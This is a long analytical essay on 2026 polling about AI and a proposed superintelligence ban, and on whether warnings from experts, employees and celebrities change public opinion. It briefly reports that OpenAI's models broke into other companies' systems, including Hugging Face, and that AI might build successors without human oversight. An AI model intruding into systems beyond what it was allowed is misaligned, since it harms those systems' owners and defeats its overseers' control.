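American legislators likely have several reasons to prefer regulation to a ban. A regulator can adjust its rules as the technology changes, while a criminal ban needs a definition that holds up in court from the first day. Regulation also has supporters that a ban lacks, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had all called for greater government oversight by September 2026, and Steinhauser's group, which wanted something short of prohibition. A ban would also forbid the superintelligence that Trump wanted America to win, and he would have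 to sign any bill that lacked the votes to override a veto. He told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Public opinion points the same way, since voters in the June survey preferred standards to a ban. But it can't be the main cause. Those voters preferred standards to no regulation by an even wider margin, yet Congress had passed no federal law on AI by the end of October. Legislators who ignore a majority that large probably do not expect many voters to punish them for it.

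## What independent pollsters find in the United States and other countries

Groups with a stake in the results commissioned most of the polls on superintelligence. University, media and commercial pollsters are not promoting AI legislation, and several choose respondents at random. But they have mostly asked about AI in general, so they have measured the public's unease about AI far better than its support for a ban on superintelligence.

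These pollsters reach people in different ways. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, use a probability panel for their joint polls. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises the latest one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center and Pew also use probability panels. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports Pew's poll on the pace of AI. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned random landline and mobile numbers. Fox News samples at random from a national file of registered voters, and a Democratic and a Republican firm direct its polls together. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) gives the results for May. Gallup worked with Bentley University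 on the survey in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). YouGov conducts The Economist's polls using an opt-in panel.

| Pollster and date (2026) | Sample | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | Adults | The same, with a "not sure" option | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
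| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Adults, opt-in | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | Adults, by telephone | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, same survey | Adults, by telephone | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
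| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults, ±3.5 points | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| Gallup | Adults | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | 39% more harm, 9% more good, 52% equal |
| Fox News, 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters, ±3 points | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% the public, 19% innovation |

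Three polls on the pace of AI, taken over seven months with different kinds of sample, gave results within two points of each other. The "not sure" option in Pew's question seems to have drawn people away from "about right" and "too slowly" but hardly anyone from "too quickly", so the two-thirds who want a slower pace are probably not guessing. Wording still affects the result slightly. When YouGov asked a similar question in early May, the figure was 71%.

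The 86% support Quinnipiac found for independent safety standards is weaker than it looks. The question mentioned a drawback, slower development, which is good practice. But about two-thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so they would see a slowdown as a benefit. Mentioning delayed medicines or a Chinese lead would have been a harder test.

Voters also agree less on who should make the rules than on the need for them. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters said the technology industry itself should oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Yet in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

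### From 73% concerned to 22% convinced

Quinnipiac's figure for human survival counts anyone who was at least somewhat concerned that future systems "could potentially" threaten it, which could reasonably include someone who put the risk at one in a hundred. Stricter questions produce much lower figures. In The Argument's survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). YouGov showed people a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, without his name, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed, even though agree/disagree questions tend to inflate agreement.

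Perhaps a quarter of Americans expect a catastrophe, and roughly another half think one is likely enough to worry about. People in the larger group might well support a ban, since a small chance of extinction could be reason enough. But they might also think good safety rules would deal with the risk.

Expecting extinction hardly seems to make AI a higher political priority. In The Argument's survey, about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely placed AI among their top two issues, compared with 6% of all voters. Those who did both made up about 2% of voters, while a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not place AI in their top two. Some of that quarter may see no political remedy, and others probably gave a quick answer to a question they had never considered.

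When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence rely heavily on the danger of AI acting on its own. A ban would also limit misuse by keeping the most capable systems from everyone, but existing models can already help criminals, and a ban limited to superintelligence would leave those models on sale.

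### What has changed since 2021

Comparing polls that word their questions differently is a poor way to find a trend, because a change in wording can shift answers more than a year of news does. Only answers to the same question, asked repeatedly, can be compared reliably, and these have changed less than headlines suggest.

Pew Research Center, which has the longest series, asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share who were mainly concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and was 51%, 50% and 52% in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Nearly all of the rise in concern therefore came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, long before most people had heard of AI agents or a proposed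 ban on superintelligence. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

In the Bentley–Gallup series, by contrast, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The last two results alone would suggest a sharp turn against AI, but the 2026 figure is almost the same as the 2023 one.

Quinnipiac has found the same recent shift. It asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, without Gallup's option of equal amounts, which most of Gallup's respondents choose. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults released in March, 55% expected more harm, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, from 38% to 34%, while the share without an opinion fell by seven, so much of the change seems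 to have come from undecided people making up their minds. By September 2026 the share expecting more harm was 53%, so opinion had settled again, even though OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems that summer.

Opinion changed most on jobs in Quinnipiac's polls. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Gallup's figure on jobs also rose, from 73% to 79%. Demand for regulation grew much less. In March 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, a rise barely larger than sampling error could produce. Quinnipiac's September release gives no earlier figure for concern about human survival, so it doesn't show whether that concern is growing.

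The best evidence on how individuals' views changed comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, because 1,241 people answered both of its 2026 surveys, in early spring and in summer. The center could therefore check whether people had changed their minds or the second survey had reached different people. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%, and the increase was just as large among those who answered both surveys. Views on broader questions hardly changed. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 percentage points, and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 2.4 points. Both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

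Annenberg also measured how firm these opinions are by correlating the same respondents' answers in spring and summer. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to other respondents, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres. Most people evidently have a real attitude to AI, but many give a noticeably different answer four months later. Opinions on banning superintelligence are unlikely to be firmer, because it is less familiar than either subject.

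### Party, sex, age and use

Majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast, but the gap between them varies from poll to poll. It was 22 points in the September AP-NORC poll (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and five in a YouGov poll about four months earlier (71% and 66%). The two polls used different samples and questions, so they don't show that the parties moved apart over the summer. When Annenberg repeated a question on regulation, the gap stayed about the same, as the share answering "too little" rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans.

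AI also divides the parties less than most subjects do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) describes a question on whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, though still 65 points. The results for independents are less clear. In Annenberg's press release for the spring survey, 72% of them wanted more regulation, but in its later tables the figure is 61%, probably because the tables count people who named no party as independents. The group had only 162 members, so neither figure supports a firm conclusion.

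Women are somewhat more worried about AI than men are. The Washington Stand, published by a conservative Christian advocacy group, reports, based on Pew's data, that 68% of women and 58% of men think AI is advancing too fast. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI.

Poll results conflict on whether younger adults are more pessimistic about AI than older adults. In Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were the most pessimistic group, with 47% expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Gallup found a similar pattern, and the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In YouGov's polling, by contrast, adults under 45 were more likely than older people to expect AI to be good for them personally and for the economy.

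Differences in the questions could explain part of this conflict, since people tend to be more hopeful about their own lives than about the country. But they cannot explain the gap on local data centres, where the questions were nearly the same. Annenberg found 70% of under-30s opposed and 8% in favour, while YouGov found 50% opposed and 32% in favour. Annenberg's margin of error for this age group is almost nine points, which is too small to account for the difference. Differences in the samples are a more likely cause, since Cruz and colleagues found distortions in group breakdowns from an opt-in platform. The probability samples are therefore more trustworthy on age.

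Young people are pessimistic about AI but no keener than older people to regulate it. Fox News found in May that 69% of voters under 30 considered federal action on AI regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. Two-thirds of the younger group put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of the older one. In Annenberg's survey, the two age groups differed little, with 74% and 70% saying the government had done too little.

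People who use AI a great deal are much less pessimistic about it than other people, but nearly as likely to want more regulation. The figures are percentages from Annenberg's summer survey.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect a negative effect on the US | Expect a positive effect | Government has done too little | Oppose local data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54 | 9 | 71 | 64 |
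| Once to a few times | 40 | 14 | 70 | 60 |
| Many times or almost daily | 29 | 29 | 63 | 60 |

It is unclear whether using AI makes people more hopeful or whether hopeful people use it more. Even if use does change minds, and everyone came to answer as heavy users do now, the share wanting more regulation would fall only from 68% to 63%. These figures give little support to companies that expect demand for rules to fade as their products spread.

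People who are more familiar with AI can be both more concerned and more excited about it. Among people who told Quinnipiac in March that they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to be excited, by 44% to 12%. This complicates a result from the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which self-described experts were unusually willing to let development go ahead.

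### Expected benefits and the race with China

Annenberg asked Americans about AI's effects in 13 areas over its two surveys. More people expected harm than benefit in 12 of them, including jobs, privacy and education. The exception was medical research, where 57% in the spring survey thought AI would be good and 16% thought it would be bad.

People respond more favorably when asked about AI in science. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* reported that 45% thought using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 35% thought it would make life worse. Of the same respondents, 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 52% expected valuable ones. Among YouGov's respondents, 37% expected AI to have good effects on them personally and 35% expected bad effects.

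People also use AI without trusting it much. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 51% had used it to research something, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% thought they could trust its information at least most of the time. When asked to imagine an AI tool proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both a human and the AI to read the scan, and 3% would have relied on the AI alone. The October 2025 statement assumes that scientific proof of safety could be a step towards public acceptance, but these answers suggest that many people would want a human in charge even with that proof.

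National rivalry may be the strongest pressure against a ban. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all. More people believed that China was ahead (36%) than that the United States was (12%).

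However, people choose care over speed by a wide margin when a question sets the two against each other. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Pew found that 77% of respondents thought American leadership at least somewhat important. If both results had come from the same sample, at least 57% of it would have wanted both leadership and care. Fox News did not tell voters that the country might lose its lead by being cautious, so its poll does not measure how many would accept second place, which the think tank ITIF says a unilateral ban would require.

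Leadership matters most to Republicans, and to men and older people, who make up large parts of the Republican coalition. Pew found that 54% of Republicans considered it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The figures were 50% for men and 36% for women, and 56% for people aged 65 and over and 26% for those under 30. Older people are also the keenest to protect the public through regulation, so their two priorities can conflict.

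### Britain and the rest of the world

British pollsters have asked about banning superintelligence more directly than most American ones, but a campaign group commissioned the best-known survey. ControlAI, which later drafted the bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced, paid YouGov to question 2,344 adults. *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported in February 2025 that 60% supported a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, so at least 47% backed both. As in the United States, many people who supported a safety requirement did not support a ban.

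ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 73% support for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence and 71% for licensing AI developers. The first question is ambiguous because someone who wants superintelligence developed slowly could agree with it.

An earlier survey shows that Britons view superintelligence differently from AI research in general. *2024 State of AI UK* (2024) found that only 21% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, close to the 23% of Americans who told Public First the same. But a ban on new AI research was the only policy tested that more people considered bad than good.

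Britons are more nervous about AI than people in other countries are on average, according to a yearly survey by the French polling company Ipsos. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in the 2026 edition, 62% of Britons said products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries. Only 29% of Britons were excited about them. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* reports that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to be excited and to think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to be nervous.

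The trend abroad does not match the American one either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the same Ipsos series, reports that the share who thought AI products did more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. In the following months, Quinnipiac recorded a sharp rise in the number of Americans who expected harm. (Ipsos gave Stanford its 2025 figures for China separately, and they may not appear in Ipsos's own reports, so its global averages may not always cover the same countries.)

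The regional divide could have several causes. Income alone probably doesn't explain it, because richer regions are more nervous about AI, yet well-paid workers in the Ipsos survey were more likely than poorly paid ones to say that AI saved them time. People in fast-growing economies may have seen new technology raise living standards in their own lifetimes, and office workers in rich countries may feel they have more to lose. Differences in who answers could also matter, since online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are more urban, educated and comfortable with technology than the general population. Willingness to agree with a pollster's statement also varies between cultures.

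The Ipsos questions ask about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which for most people means chatbots, translation apps or shopping recommendations. Someone in Jakarta can be excited about these and still be horrified by a machine that outperforms every human. Ipsos found that the same person is often both excited and nervous. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, finds signs that the American and British publics lean towards concern but cautions against generalising to other parts of the world. Polling in China and India mostly concerns everyday AI, so their publics' views on a ban remain largely unknown.

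That gap matters because a ban could hardly work without China, and the October 2025 statement does not specify whose acceptance counts. If "strong public buy-in" meant agreement in every large AI power, the public in excited countries might agree long before Americans or Britons did. If it meant a majority of the world's people, Asia would carry the most weight because more than half of them live there. People in nervous countries could then have to live with a technology that only people elsewhere had accepted.

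Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that people trust their own governments and the European Union to regulate AI more than they trust the United States or China. This matters for enforcing a ban, because the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would start with a council of the United States and China. Americans are divided on working with other countries. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of voters said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% said it should act independently, with six in ten Democrats favoring coordination and six in ten Republicans favoring independent action.

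### How many would stop

In one question, an independent pollster came close to asking about a halt. In September 2026 Quinnipiac gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do and asked which was nearest to their own view. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

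This is a better guide to support for stopping than the 64% who think AI is developing too fast, because people had to choose between stopping and something milder. Most chose the milder option, which fits the CBS News finding that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. But the 30% is higher than the 21% who preferred a ban to safety standards in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. Mandatory standards may be a more attractive alternative to a ban than a vague slowdown is, or Quinnipiac's condition may have been easier to accept, since evaluating a system's safety might take weeks and proving it might take decades.

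Neither figure measures opinion on superintelligence alone, and Quinnipiac did not mention a law, so the 30% could be higher or lower than actual support for banning superintelligence.

Legislators can confidently cite these polls in support of requiring safety testing, because the majorities are large, include both parties, and appear in random samples as well as volunteer ones. They can also cite the polls as evidence that the public would be willing to listen to a case for prohibiting superintelligence, but they would need a poll that asked a different question to show that the public supports prohibition.

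## Whether warnings from experts, employees and celebrities change opinion

Most Americans were already uneasy about AI before 2026, when unions, churches, AI company employees, chief executives and YouTube presenters told them to worry more. Such warnings can have several effects, and campaigners often take evidence of one as evidence of the others. A warning can get attention, which audience figures and internet searches measure fairly well. It can change beliefs, but to show that, researchers have to choose at random who sees the warning, or at least interview the same people before and after it. It can also make a view respectable, so that a Republican or an AI company employee, for example, feels free to express it. To detect this, researchers could ask people what they think others on their own side believe, or watch whether politicians and employees start to speak up.

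### Unions, employees, a resignation and paid creators

Both organisations and famous people endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) lists endorsers including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, and the unions of teachers and actors. It also lists the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Beck and Rice, who had all signed the October 2025 statement, endorsed the declaration too, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. A union or a church can reach members who would ignore a stranger, but its endorsement shows only what its leaders think. The length of the list means little, because it includes a sports photography website and repeats several names.

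In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Their letter does not mention public consent or a ban on superintelligence.

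*Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the signature list from 28 July, lists 1,134 people, 47% of them from Anthropic, 29% from OpenAI, 17% from Google and 5% from Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total soon passed 1,200 and included senior executives. Dean Ball had criticised the October 2025 statement for having no enforcement plan. He later joined OpenAI and signed this statement, which asks for the means to carry out a slowdown.

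Jacob Coxon had signed it as well. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned from Anthropic and left the industry after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argues that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. His last point resembles the October statement's case for public buy-in.

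Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10% and admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also considered the risk from present models low and stayed in his job. Common Dreams quotes several other researchers who backed Coxon, though their concerns differed. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote about extinction, while Jonathan Richard Schwarz, another former DeepMind researcher, objected to the power that AI companies were accumulating.

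Four days after the resignation, the leaders of four AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, though none asked for a ban. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic began with a 3,800-word essay. Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed with him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work.

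Campaigners also paid people who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, California, for about a dozen online creators. One had made videos about novels, and others had campaigned on climate change. During the fellowship, 60% of their output had to concern AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

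### Attention

Paying creators gets attention. ControlAI's YouTube channel received about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established channel received 1.6 million. An episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. Coxon had no sponsor, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. However, figures like that usually count views rather than people, and many viewers would have read only a line or two.

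A video may also draw a large audience more because of its title than its message. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said at a Frame Fellowship event that one of his videos had flopped until he changed "blackmail" in its title to "murder". It then got 10 million views. The video described the same experiment under both titles, so the difference in views doesn't measure how many people it persuaded.

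Attention to the warnings of 2023 seems to have faded quickly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Searches are weak evidence of belief, since someone can take a warning seriously without looking it up, but these results suggest that news about identifiable victims made people more curious about regulation than the two open letters had.

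### Experiments on the message

The largest experiments tested whether warnings of extinction distract the public from harms AI already causes, as some critics claim. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms such as biased decisions, or as beneficial. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, the catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they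 saw.

Even a few headlines can change the beliefs people report, at least for the length of a survey. But people can worry about catastrophe without supporting a ban, and the alarming articles that Hou and colleagues tested did not clearly change readers' views on losing control of AI.

The tone of a warning may affect which policy people support. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, some saw messages about extinction and other AI catastrophes that appealed to fear, hope or both, and a control group saw none. Fear increased people's sense of the risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Hope increased support for regulation most, apparently because it also made people more confident that regulation would work. Campaigners for mandatory standards might therefore do better with a hopeful message, and campaigners for a halt with a frightening one. A movement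 that wants both would have to choose between them or use different messages for different audiences.

In a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival, Alexia Georgiadis measured larger changes. She showed ten news articles and videos to ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Before and after seeing them, participants listed likely causes of human extinction and estimated the chance that AI would cause it within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and 40% of participants moved AI up their list or added it.

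These figures probably exaggerate the effect. The study had no control group, and people who answer the same question just before and just after a video about AI killing everyone can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. The participants came from Prolific, whose American members, one reader pointed out, are more liberal and better educated than the public. Georgiadis did not measure how long the effect lasted, but she cites research in which about half of such effects persisted, which would leave a rise of roughly 3.4 points.

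The study is more informative about differences between the items. The share of participants whose awareness rose ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the item. With groups this small, chance would typically have produced a range of about 21 points even if all ten items had been equally effective, so some almost certainly worked better than others. Videos did better than articles.

### Jobs, children or extinction?

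Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about work and children. They write that people avoid reminders of death and tend to underestimate exponential growth, and that most find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They think campaigners can create demand for regulation by appealing to worries people already have, and that the resulting laws could also reduce the extreme risks.

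A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the superintelligence statement appeared, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. But it only ranks the 18 messages and doesn't show whether any of them persuaded people. Even the lowest-ranked message may have done so. The results are therefore compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, who found that warnings of catastrophe increase concern about catastrophe. They also found that present harms worry people more, which is presumably why messages about jobs and children ranked highest.

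Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. Without one unpopular line about an AI therapist, the mental health theme would have scored about average. The abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in the detailed results. Most of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or study its risks, and one, the Seismic Foundation, later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Their result is unlikely to be wishful thinking, since it counts against the message that many of their allies favour most.

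It is less certain whether concern about jobs would mobilise people. Participants in focus groups cared a great deal about work but rarely saw it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. People like them might find a message about jobs compelling and still not write to a legislator. They also might not support a ban on superintelligence, because someone who objects to AI because of jobs might be satisfied with retraining, unemployment insurance or a tax on automation, none of which would stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

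### Whether the speaker matters

These experiments mostly varied the content or tone of a message. To learn whether the speaker matters, a researcher would have to give everyone the same warning and randomly change only the name attached to it: an AI scientist, a chief executive, an actor, a politician from the reader's own party or from the other one, or nobody. Such a test needs many people, because the effect of a name is probably small. The number required in each group is roughly:

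n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share who would support the policy without seeing a name, and d is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. If 60% support a ban and a famous name adds five points, each group needs about 1,500 people, so testing five names against an unsigned version takes about 9,000. Detecting a five-point difference between a name's effect on Republicans and its effect on Democrats would take about four times as many.

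Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers a much rougher comparison. Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules. In late July, groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to show their reactions to a script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For a second round in August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible to them.

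The comparison suggests that an event can persuade people whom famous names do not. But Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For instance, it replaced an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes might have made the script more persuasive. Focus groups are also small, and participants influence one another.

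In the first round, participants supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This finding may matter more for policy. If it holds for the wider public, campaigners do not need to convince anyone that AI might end humanity to win support for safety standards, though they probably do to win support for a ban, which gives up far more.

In the Existential Risk Observatory's study, a CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking seemed especially effective. One reader attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius and his distance from party politics. Another credited James Barrat, a writer who also appears in the clip and speaks very well. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the clips differed in arguments, length and style as well as speaker.

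Research shows that a celebrity can sometimes change how people vote. In *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (2013), the economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement won Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. They used sales of the books she recommended and subscriptions to her magazine to measure where she had most influence. But conditions were unusually favourable, because voters were choosing between candidates of the same party with similar policies, and Winfrey's audience had been buying what she recommended for years. Prince Harry has no comparable record of guiding Americans' choices, and the October 2025 statement asked for an opinion on an unfamiliar law.

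Parties may have more influence than celebrities. In experiments reported in *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge a welfare proposal. Their views depended almost entirely on the position he attributed to their party and hardly at all on how generous the proposal was. The students denied that the party had swayed them. The political scientist John Bullock found a weaker effect in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). When people also received plenty of information about a policy, the information affected them at least as much as their party's position did.

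Few people know much about superintelligence, so the parties could strongly influence opinion if they took clear sides. A Republican in September 2026 could hear Bannon supporting a prohibition and Trump promising to win the race for superintelligence. Trump has more influence than Bannon over most Republicans, and Sanders's sponsorship of a ban gives them another reason to oppose it. Pollsters could measure the effect of his sponsorship by naming him as the sponsor for a random half of their respondents.

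People may also listen more to those they know than to anyone famous. Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies of elections going back to the 1940s, in which conversations with respected members of the community influenced voters more than the mass media did. If that applies to AI, the unions and churches behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration could matter more than its celebrities, provided they discuss it with their members.

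### Did the October 2025 signatories create the majority?

The survey dates rule out the simplest version of this claim, that respondents were following the people who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement. The institute's survey, in which 64% of adults did not support superhuman AI, ended on 5 October 2025, 17 days before the institute published the statement and the names of its signatories. Polls in 2023 had already found majorities for preventing or banning superintelligence, and 44% of Americans told YouGov that year that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

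The statement might still have increased opposition that already existed, but repeated polls show no sign of a large shift. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, not significantly different from September 2025. Pew's long-running measure of concern about AI also barely changed between 2025 and 2026. Neither question was about superintelligence, so the answers might not reflect a change of opinion on that subject alone.

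These polls would probably miss a small effect. When two surveys each have a margin of error of 3.5 points, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly five points between them. If a fifth of adults heard about the statement and one in ten of those changed their minds, support would rise by only two points, or about five million people.

Opinion may have moved more in September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) drew on a poll taken on 18–21 September, after Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' declarations. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its survey to that week's warnings. However, Quinnipiac found almost no change between March and September in the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

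Even where concern did rise, the warnings were not the only possible cause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists some of the year's other news. In April, Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at finding security flaws. In June, it warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked other companies. People who became more worried may have been reacting to these events, which also prompted many of the warnings.

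The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveys the same people repeatedly, so its data could help show whether warnings change opinion. But its summer survey ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure and seven weeks before Coxon resigned. A third survey of the same people could show whose views changed afterwards and whether they had heard of Coxon. A randomised experiment would be better, because a survey would still make it hard to separate the effect of the news from existing differences between people who follow it and people who don't.

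The Data for Progress poll on the Sanders–Casar bill cannot show an effect of the resignation either. It came out the day after Coxon quit, so most of its 1,300 respondents had probably answered before they could read his posts.

### Respectability and party

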